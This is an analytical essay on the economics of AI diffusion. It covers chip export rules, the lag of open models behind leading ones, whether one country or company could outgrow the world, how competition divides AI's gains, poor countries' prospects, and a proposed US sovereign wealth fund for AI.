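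### Chips, electricity and export rules

A follower can copy a method much faster than it can build a chip factory or a power station. The United States has tried to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Before November 2026, exporters already needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese developer could rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any.

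A rule that took effect on 19 November targets the rental of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of the same generation to train V3 in 2024, so the limit is low for a company that wants to train a leading model.

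The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, though American companies there are exempt if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The government also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to sort countries into tiers, which it had never enforced.

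China's own chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. China could make up some of the difference by linking many more chips, but it would have to manufacture and power them. Electricity is also a problem for European developers, who pay significantly more for it than American ones, as Negele and colleagues point out.

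### Models that developers keep back

A leader can also slow diffusion by not selling its best system. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before others had a similar tool. That model showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A restricted release keeps most customers from buying access and gives copiers few answers to train their own models on. It doesn't stop researchers from changing jobs or followers from making the same discovery themselves.

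Developers can use a model privately for months before anyone else sees it, and most measures of the lag leave out that time. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for six months and then releases it, and an open model matches it four months later. The published lag would be four months, but the laboratory would have been ten months ahead. Epoch's data list a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no score. Published figures become a less reliable measure of the lead as leaders hold models back more often.

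### Is the lag getting longer?

Some signs suggest that restriction is working. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but better defences against distillation have helped to delay it, according to a person quoted by The Business Times. The new chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies might have other reasons for delays.

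Longer gaps between releases could increase the lag substantially, because it grows every day that followers release nothing better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Suppose its developer, Moonshot, were the only one releasing open models, and each was three months behind the frontier at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine between releases and average six. If it released one a year, the lag would grow to 15 months and average nine. In practice, other developers' releases would shorten the lag somewhat.

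The measurements don't yet show a clear increase in the lag. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but AISI's range fell, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3, which had been 95 days behind. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months but gives no calculation. The chip rule is too new to have affected any of these models. If the reported delays are right, its effect should start to appear in 2027.

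Followers are also looking for ways around the restrictions. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Moonshot has also been trying to rent chips in Europe. Z.AI says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. If that is true, better methods could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

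### Having a model and being able to run it

A country can download a leading open model in a day and still lack the chips to offer it to most of its people. GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would need 3,000 gigabytes of memory. Just holding one copy would take 11 Nvidia Rubins, with 288 gigabytes each, or 21 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, with 144 gigabytes each.

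Serving many people takes far more chips and electricity. Suppose a server with 16 chips can answer 500 people at once and uses 25 kilowatts, including cooling. A country would then need 2,000 servers, with 32,000 chips and 50 megawatts of electricity, to serve a million people at once. A smaller model would need fewer chips and less electricity but would be less capable.

A country without enough chips can rent an open model from a foreign host. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled through its paid interface at the end of March 2026. Renting an open model is safer than depending on a single closed one, because the customer can move to another host and keep the same model. But if all the hosts are abroad, foreign governments can still cut off access.

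AI use has spread much less evenly than the models themselves. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People there may be able to download models that are only months behind the frontier but still be much further behind in what they can use.

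## Could a leader's advantage become permanent?

Followers can demand a share of the gains as long as they can copy the leader, buy from its rivals or withhold something it needs. They would lose that power if the leader pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Past leads have not lasted. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, points out in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors. The case that a lead in AI could last rests mainly on two kinds of feedback, in which a larger economy grows faster and a technological lead helps the leader get further ahead.

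### Growth that speeds up with size

Under ordinary growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If economies of 30 and 20 both grow by 3 percent a year for fifty years, they reach about 132 and 88, and the larger is still 1.5 times the size of the smaller.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could change this. A country can't quickly turn its income into more adult workers, but it could spend that income on computers and robots that do the same work. They would produce more output, which would pay for more computers and robots. Together with ordinary technical progress, this would make growth faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson, who calls the essay speculative, illustrates the idea with an equation:

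Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so when an economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too.

Suppose the economies of 30 and 20 follow this equation, with no trade between them and no copying. When k × 30 × t reaches 0.9, the larger economy has grown to 30 ÷ 0.1, or 300. For the smaller one, k × 20 × t is 0.6, so it has grown to 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The ratio has risen from 1.5 to 6. If the larger economy was growing by 3 percent a year at the start, it reaches this point after 30 years. Three years later the two economies are at 3,000 and 59, and the ratio is 51.

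The equation gives infinite output four months after that, so it can describe growth only until something runs out. Davidson's argument requires much less growth. An economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 percent a year. If output later doubles every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large as its rival's.

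### Trade, suppliers and copying

Trade lets several smaller economies grow as if they were one large one. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the countries producing the other 75 percent traded with each other but not with the United States, then under the equation their combined output would grow from 75 to 750 while US output grew from 25 to about 36, and the US share would fall below 5 percent. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

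He thinks a lead in AI could give the United States more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain would give the United States about 70 percent. But Britain's share rose only from 1 percent to 8 percent over those four centuries, which is weak evidence that any country could pass half.

An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already start with a majority of world output, 50.5 percent on Davidson's rounded figures. Any member could end that majority by leaving, so a follower inside the alliance would have a lot of bargaining power, at least at first.

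A leader also depends on foreign suppliers. The United States can't make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them would mean rediscovering much of what ASML knows. Suppose a leader with 60 percent of world output stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader still has 60 percent of what remains. If its output then doubles every year, it recovers in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a government might accept such a loss in return for dominance, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that protect its lead. The government could also withdraw from trade gradually.

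His reply works only if the leader doesn't lose a much larger share of its output than everyone else. If the leader's output fell to a third, from 60 to 20, and the others' fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. Countries with essential suppliers could keep some leverage for as long as those suppliers remained that hard for the leader to replace.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead could become permanent. Followers can take apart a leader's machines as well as copy its models. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both firms gain, but German engineers also learn how to build robots, and the seller has no reason to treat that as a drawback. Many of the new machines would probably be built abroad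 anyway, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States.

Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies that extends current export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

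Even without such an effort, copying might become too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, the leader would make a century of progress at the old rate in the year a follower took to copy a machine. But this assumes that the follower has no comparable AI. If it can rent the leader's model, or has one that is almost as good, it can copy faster too.

Members of a winning alliance might also fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who expect this may prefer not to form the alliance. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, because a common ideology could hold an alliance together, and the government of a single country could keep part of its economy from splitting off.

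Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then need more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than the $400 trillion or so that the rest of the world owns. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month to pass that total, ending with $512 trillion. He estimates that capital would double only about once a year just after AGI arrives, though he later added that more advanced AI might speed this up considerably.

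Even a country that outgrew the world would not necessarily stay ahead. Davidson expects technology to reach its limits eventually, after which the leader would stop growing and others would catch up. To keep its lead, the leader would have to claim resources that others could never match. He suggests solar energy in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Other countries might use force to prevent this, but he deliberately leaves military action out of the argument.

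### A lead that feeds on itself

A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up by economic means. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a leading bloc and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, how widely they use AI ("deployment"), the hardware available to run it, and other capital. The leader has a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades.

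The gaps tend to close as the follower copies technology, adopts AI and builds data centres. Three feedbacks can keep them open:

- Better AI may speed up research on the next AI, so that AI in effect improves itself.
- Wider use may produce data and experience that improve the technology, which then encourages still wider use. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.
- Higher income may pay for more hardware, which allows more use, better technology and still higher income.

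The simplest case has plentiful hardware and capital that adjusts quickly. Once the head start has faded, two equations describe it:

Yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

If a or d is negative, the corresponding gap tends to close by itself. b and c measure how much each gap widens the other. The blocs converge if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

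Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the blocs converge. Two equal gaps would shrink by about 10 percent a year, because each loses 20 percent and regains 10. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the same gaps grow by about 10 percent a year, even though the follower copies as fast as before. If AI's self-improvement makes a positive, the blocs can't converge. Sytsma assumes that d is always negative, so a × d would be negative and couldn't exceed b × c.

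A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but the leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year without feedback, and that use improves technology quickly (b is 0.5). By Sytsma's formula, the blocs then converge if spending on AI infrastructure is about 5 percent of output and diverge if it is 10 percent. He compares 10 percent to wartime mobilisation and puts current world spending on cloud infrastructure at a few tenths of a percent.

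### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In 2,024 runs, or 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. The blocs converged in about 21 percent of runs. In the other 28 percent, they diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

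A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but had little effect on how often the blocs converged. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast capital.

According to Sytsma's article, self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that ended in extreme dominance. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove only 2. Dominance took a median of about 14.5 years without self-improving AI, compared with 10 years with it.

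Sytsma stresses that dominance doesn't require AI that improves itself. That is true in the model, but the overall figure of 51 percent depends heavily on how often he assumes self-improvement. His range for a runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the draws are positive. That implies roughly 2,500 runs with self-improving AI and 1,500 without it. About 78 percent of the runs with it ended in extreme dominance, compared with about 5 percent of those without it. For readers who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, the 5 percent figure is more relevant than the 51 percent.

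The ranges are partly guesswork. The upper limit for self-improvement comes from an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma uses four. He also assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed lasts as an advantage over the follower. He lets b and c vary from 0 to 1 because they are "entirely without empirical precedent".

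He also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits other countries' use of the leader's AI through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy kept the leader from reaching 100 times the follower's income by year twenty.

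| Follower's policy | With self-improving AI | Without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The figures for AI that doesn't improve itself come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look. With self-improving AI, strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower began early, roughly twice as often as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts.

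These results probably overstate the follower's prospects. Sytsma represents each policy by changing numbers in the model, and doesn't ask how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chips, what that would cost, or how the leader would retaliate. A follower that makes an essential part might be able to do it, but most others would need allies. A follower that acts early would also be acting before anyone knows whether the lead will last.

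### How far the two arguments agree

Davidson expects copying to hold a leader back unless the leader's government makes a great effort to prevent it. In Sytsma's model, a leader can pull away even while the follower keeps copying, if the feedbacks are stronger than the effect of copying. But leaders in the model rarely became extremely dominant without self-improving AI, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

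Sytsma may also have set the rate of copying too low. Even at the fastest rate he allows, a technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve if nothing else affects it, whereas open-weight models have recently matched leading public ones within months. The comparison is rough, because his gap is in the technology of a whole economy, which takes longer to change than a model.

Self-improving AI accounts for nearly all the extreme cases in Sytsma's simulations, but Davidson's main argument depends less on it. In Davidson's account, growth speeds up because output is reinvested in more AI and robot workers, though a burst of self-improvement could help the leader pass half of world output. Sytsma's blocs start out equal, so a small country with a head start could in principle come to dominate a large one.

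Sytsma's model has no third countries, alliances or trade in goods, so it can't test Davidson's point that the rest of the world could combine against a leader. It also assumes that the rate of copying stays the same as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if copying sped up instead, the gap could settle at a very large size rather than grow forever. Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the report's opening pages, but writes in the conclusion that rivals could still contest the leader's advantage.

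He also assumes that AI stays under human control, and he leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military power. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that it would give the leader such power, at least over a nuclear-armed follower.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

Davidson's argument and Sytsma's main model both assume AI that can do every job. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also considers such AI, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth would speed up after 150 years at about 2 percent a year in the United States. But he expects "weak links", the tasks that slow down everything else, to delay this. For example, personal computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

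Suppose filling an order takes ten steps of one hour each. If AI makes five of them instant, the job takes five hours and the firm works twice as fast. If it makes nine instant, the job takes one hour and the firm works ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps, which is why Jones thinks growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold it back.

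Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the American economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their preliminary paper projects output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches growth of 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than they assume, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

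The disagreement is only partly about how good AI will become. Graylin's figure of 2.5 percent growth comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey of 69 leading economists and other respondents by the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors. The median economist expected this modest growth despite substantial advances in AI by 2030. The forecast offers little evidence about the decades after 2030, when Davidson's feedback might begin.

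If weak links keep growth near 2 or 3 percent everywhere, a leader with an economy of 30 won't outgrow a follower with an economy of 20. Weak links also help followers bargain, because a leader can't easily do without whoever supplies the slowest step. But they wouldn't protect followers if only the leader's growth sped up. If the leader's economy grew by 13 percent a year while the others grew by 3 percent, its size relative to theirs would be about two and a half times as large after a decade.

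## Who captures the gains when AI firms compete?

A follower can gain from AI without catching the leader, as long as the technology is worth more to it than what it pays. The price depends mostly on what else the follower could buy.

### How the price divides the value

Suppose an AI system can plan a week's production for a manufacturer. The plan is worth $100 to the manufacturer, and the computing power costs the seller $10. That leaves $90 of value after costs, and the price determines how the manufacturer and the seller split it.

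| Who is selling | Highest price | Seller keeps | Manufacturer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| Two equal rivals | $10 | $0 | $90 |
| A leader, and a rival whose version is worth $70 | $40 | $30 | $60 |

A lone seller can charge the full $100 if it knows what the task is worth. It rarely knows this exactly, so even a monopoly usually leaves buyers some of the gains. Two equal rivals undercut each other until the price falls to $10.

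In the last case, the weaker rival limits the leader's price, as the free model did in the factory country. At $10 the rival's version would leave the manufacturer $60 better off, so the leader can't charge more than $40. Its $30 profit is only the value of its lead, the difference between a product worth $100 and one worth $70. If the rival improves its version until it is worth $95, the leader's profit drops to $5, even though its own product is as good as before.

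The $10 covers running the model but not developing it. Suppose the leader spent $60 million on development and sells 500,000 tasks a month at a $30 profit each. It earns $15 million a month, so it needs to keep its lead for four months to recover the money. If a rival catches up after two months, buyers then get the model at running cost, and the leader's investors bear the remaining $30 million of development spending.

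### American AI in German factories

Davidson applies similar reasoning to trade in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. He imagines American AI systems instructing a German firm's skilled workers on how to build robots with the firm's own factory, machines and materials. A single American seller could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several American developers compete for the business, Davidson thinks the German firm might keep most of the gain.

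But factories compete too. If a thousand factories could all use the AI to make the same robot, they would undercut one another, and most of the gain would go to whoever buys the robots. A factory owner can keep the gain only by having something the others lack, such as a rare machine or an unusually skilled workforce. Competition among developers therefore moves the gain out of the AI industry to the owners of whatever is still scarce, or to customers if nothing is. In *AI’s Economic Winners*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects some countries to have leverage because they dominate a single input. Nvidia, for instance, relies heavily on China for critical minerals.

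Davidson's argument fails if only one developer is left, either because it is far ahead or because a price war has ruined the others. It can also fail with several developers if they stop competing on price, which they can do without a secret agreement. Suppose two equal rivals both charge $100 for the task, which the manufacturer orders once a month, and each wins half the orders. Each earns $45 a month on average. If one cuts its price to $99, it wins the next order and earns $89, but its rival responds and the price falls to $10, which only covers the cost of the task. After two months the price-cutter has earned $89 instead of the $90 it could have expected at the old price, and it falls another $45 behind every month after that.

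AI developers may be able to keep prices high without agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion. Developers publish many of their prices, so rivals can easily spot a cut and punish it with cuts of their own. But products change every few months, which makes it hard to keep to a common price, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it soon has less to lose by starting a price war.

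Developers could also buy the factories. Davidson raises this possibility but thinks direct purchase would be slow. Even spending $1 trillion a year, a company would need about 200 years to buy half of the world's physical capital. But to take the German firm's share, a developer would only need to buy the parts of that capital that are hard to replace, which cost far less.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

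The best-known estimate of what innovators earn from their work comes from a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that profits would rise strongly with productivity if innovators kept most of the savings from new methods, but that prices would fall instead if competition passed the savings on. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the value they created, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year. By his estimate, they kept about 2.2 percent over the whole life of an innovation.

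Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor collects $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and less each year after that. If people discount future money by 9 percent a year, the inventor's income is worth about $24 today and society's savings are worth about $1,111, so the inventor's share is 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus extended the estimate to individual industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains. "Schumpeterian" profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns by innovating. Nordhaus uses the alchemist to warn investors that someone who learned to turn lead into gold cheaply would not stay rich for long, because gold would become cheap once others learned the trick.

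AI developers may well keep more than 7 percent at first, because few firms can build a leading model. But rivals catch up much faster than Nordhaus assumed. If a developer starts with a third of the value, like the leader in the manufacturer's example, and its share halves every four months, the same calculation leaves it with less than 2 percent. If its lead never faded, it would keep the full third.

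Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy, including many small improvements that nobody could protect, and his data end before smartphones and cloud computing. Some innovators in the period he studied became extremely rich, and even a small share of a large enough total is a great deal of money. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before its planned share listing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). If that were 2.2 percent of the value of its innovations, the total would be about $68 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Investors who find that implausible must believe that Anthropic will keep a much larger share than innovators have in the past, or that its shares are overpriced.

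### What developers earn now

So far, the two largest independent developers have spent more than they earned.

| | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | more than $8 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from leaked accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and Anthropic's come from a draft prospectus covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The quarterly results are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two firms' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some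 such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

OpenAI's accounts look much like the manufacturer's example with development costs added. In 2025 it spent $7.5 billion on delivering its services, well below its revenue of $13.1 billion. It lost money mainly because it spent another $19.2 billion on research and development. Its total spending was about $34 billion, so investors paid more than 60 cents of every dollar it spent. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. The rest already get a share of the gains by using it for free, which OpenAI's investors are helping to pay for.

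Competition is keeping prices low. Jacobs describes pressure on prices from rivals such as Anthropic, and business customers have begun to ask for clearer returns on their spending. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office work, at half the price of two others in its range. But earlier price cuts also helped OpenAI grow in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's results show what a lead can be worth. Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026, partly because of its popular coding tool. In the first half of the year it spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure, about 55 percent of its revenue, down from twice its revenue a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but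 $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because Anthropic's rising value made its convertible notes worth more. The small operating loss in the third quarter suggests the profit isn't yet secure.

Much of the money goes to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure over the coming years. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, but they can also gain from its success because they own part of it, sell it computing power and resell its models. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, more than half its budget for that work.

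OpenAI's investors may have to go on paying for some time. In February 2026 the company expected to use up $25 billion of cash that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). By December it expected to use $45 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI hopes to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027. If it doesn't, and investors lose patience, it will have to raise prices or spend less on new models. Some of what buyers gain from today's low prices may therefore not last.

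### Why low prices may not be enough for poor countries

Davidson's argument works well for Germany, which has plenty of factories and engineers. A country with few of either has less to combine with cheap AI. Low wages also make automation less worthwhile. If a worker can plan the week's production for $3, no manufacturer will pay $10 for an AI system to do it, even though competition has left the seller no profit at that price.

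The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in December 2025 that AI could start a "Next Great Divergence" between countries. According to Fortune, its report predicts that wealthy nations will get most of the gains unless governments act. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are not online, and Schellekens (2025), presenting the report in *The Next Great Divergence*, writes that only one in four city dwellers there can use basic spreadsheet functions. Cheaper models alone would do little for people who lack internet access or basic computer skills.

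AI could add about 2 percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific, according to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). But Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the region, expects productivity to rise by 3 to 5 percent in finance and by less than 1 percent in farming, which employs many of the region's poorest people. Poorer countries also have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs.

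Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the UN's innovation lab, doubts that cheap goods can make a country prosperous. She describes villages where people own smartphones but live on dirt floors without sanitation. Existing models can be expensive for poor users and may work badly in their languages. Developers have little reason to create tools for people who can't pay much. Drug companies have neglected diseases found mainly in poor countries, and an AI system that could discover drugs might do little for those diseases too.

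ChatGDP, a blog by a grant-maker who funds work on economic growth in poor countries, tried in 2026 to estimate the cost of slow adoption. Its model treats the economy as a collection of tasks done by either machines or people:

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, growth speeds up because output depends more on machines, which a country can keep adding, and less on workers, whose number grows slowly.

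In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18 percent a year. Developing countries follow the same path 10 years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. By then they have missed ten years of growth at 18 percent, which would leave any economy more than four times as large as ten years at 2 percent would. The blog values adopting AI one year sooner at $42.6 trillion in today's money, for 5.4 billion people.

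The 10-year delay rests partly on a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. It found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has grown. The model also gives a delay of about ten years if machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country and their cost halves every three years, because catching up then takes a little over three halvings. The blog compares a robot that costs $50,000 a year with a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000 and one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. The robot would save the Seattle employer $15,000 a year but cost the Malawian employer an extra $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans for machines and often lack reliable electricity to run them.

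The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI raised growth from 2 to only 4 percent, missing ten years of the faster growth would cost about 18 percent of income, not 80 percent. The blog's author accepts that most mainstream economists expect even slower growth, and presents the model as a guide to what would follow if they are wrong. The author also concedes that the argument matters much less if robots can't do most physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in it.

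The model also omits trade. Rich economies might buy more minerals from poor ones and sell them cheap electric cars and medicines. The author replies that people still need an income to buy cheap imports, and expects the new demand to be limited mostly to minerals, energy and tourism. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks assuming a fixed delay is too optimistic. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, so some countries may never complete the path.

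### What competition policy can do

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how competition could break down completely, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear their rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use that advantage to buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, until they form an "AI black hole" that has absorbed much of the world economy. They also become partners of the state because AI matters to national security. They could then punish a country or a company by cutting off its AI.

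In that world, Davidson's German firm would have no second seller to turn to and perhaps no factory of its own. Carvalho accepts that this part of his argument depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models. At present, short leads and capable free models weaken that part of the argument. Anthropic's $518 billion of commitments support it, because few newcomers could match them.

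Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits. Authorities could stop a developer from buying a close rival or a supplier that its rivals need. They could also prevent cloud companies from favouring the developers they partly own, and punish firms that agree on prices. Such measures would protect the manufacturer's $60 or $90 without the government having to set a price.

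But authorities can't make a frontier model cheap to develop. If the market can support only two or three developers, breaking them up might leave firms too small to pay for the next model. A German manufacturer also depends partly on how strictly American authorities police American developers, and the US government may prefer strong national champions to cheap exports. Schellekens recommends competition policy mainly for countries that already have a lot of capacity, and says those with the least should first work on basic access and affordability.

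Even when competition works well and makes services cheaper, it doesn't replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI. This is one reason some people want the public to own part of the industry.

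## What share are citizens demanding at home?

The most ambitious plan for public ownership comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half of every large AI company. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, such as the one Norway built from its oil money. President Trump, OpenAI and several British politicians have suggested milder versions of the idea.

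### What the Sanders bill would do

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robots or large models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The levy would therefore apply to chip makers such as Nvidia and companies that rent out computing power, as well as to frontier developers.

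Companies would pay in new shares, not cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund, so someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, whenever a company later issued shares to investors or as staff pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion after the first levy, and the fund owns half. If the developer then raises $10 billion from new investors, it is worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, so its stake grows from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. This would make it more expensive for a firm like OpenAI, which relies largely on investors' money, to stay in the race.

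Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Google, for example, would have to split its AI from its search engine. Read literally, the rule would also stop Amazon from owning part of Anthropic.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass anything. It would also choose as many directors as its votes allowed, and those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

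The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. That rule stops it from using its stakes in all of them to keep prices high. But the rule might also stop it from slowing all the developers down together, although Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

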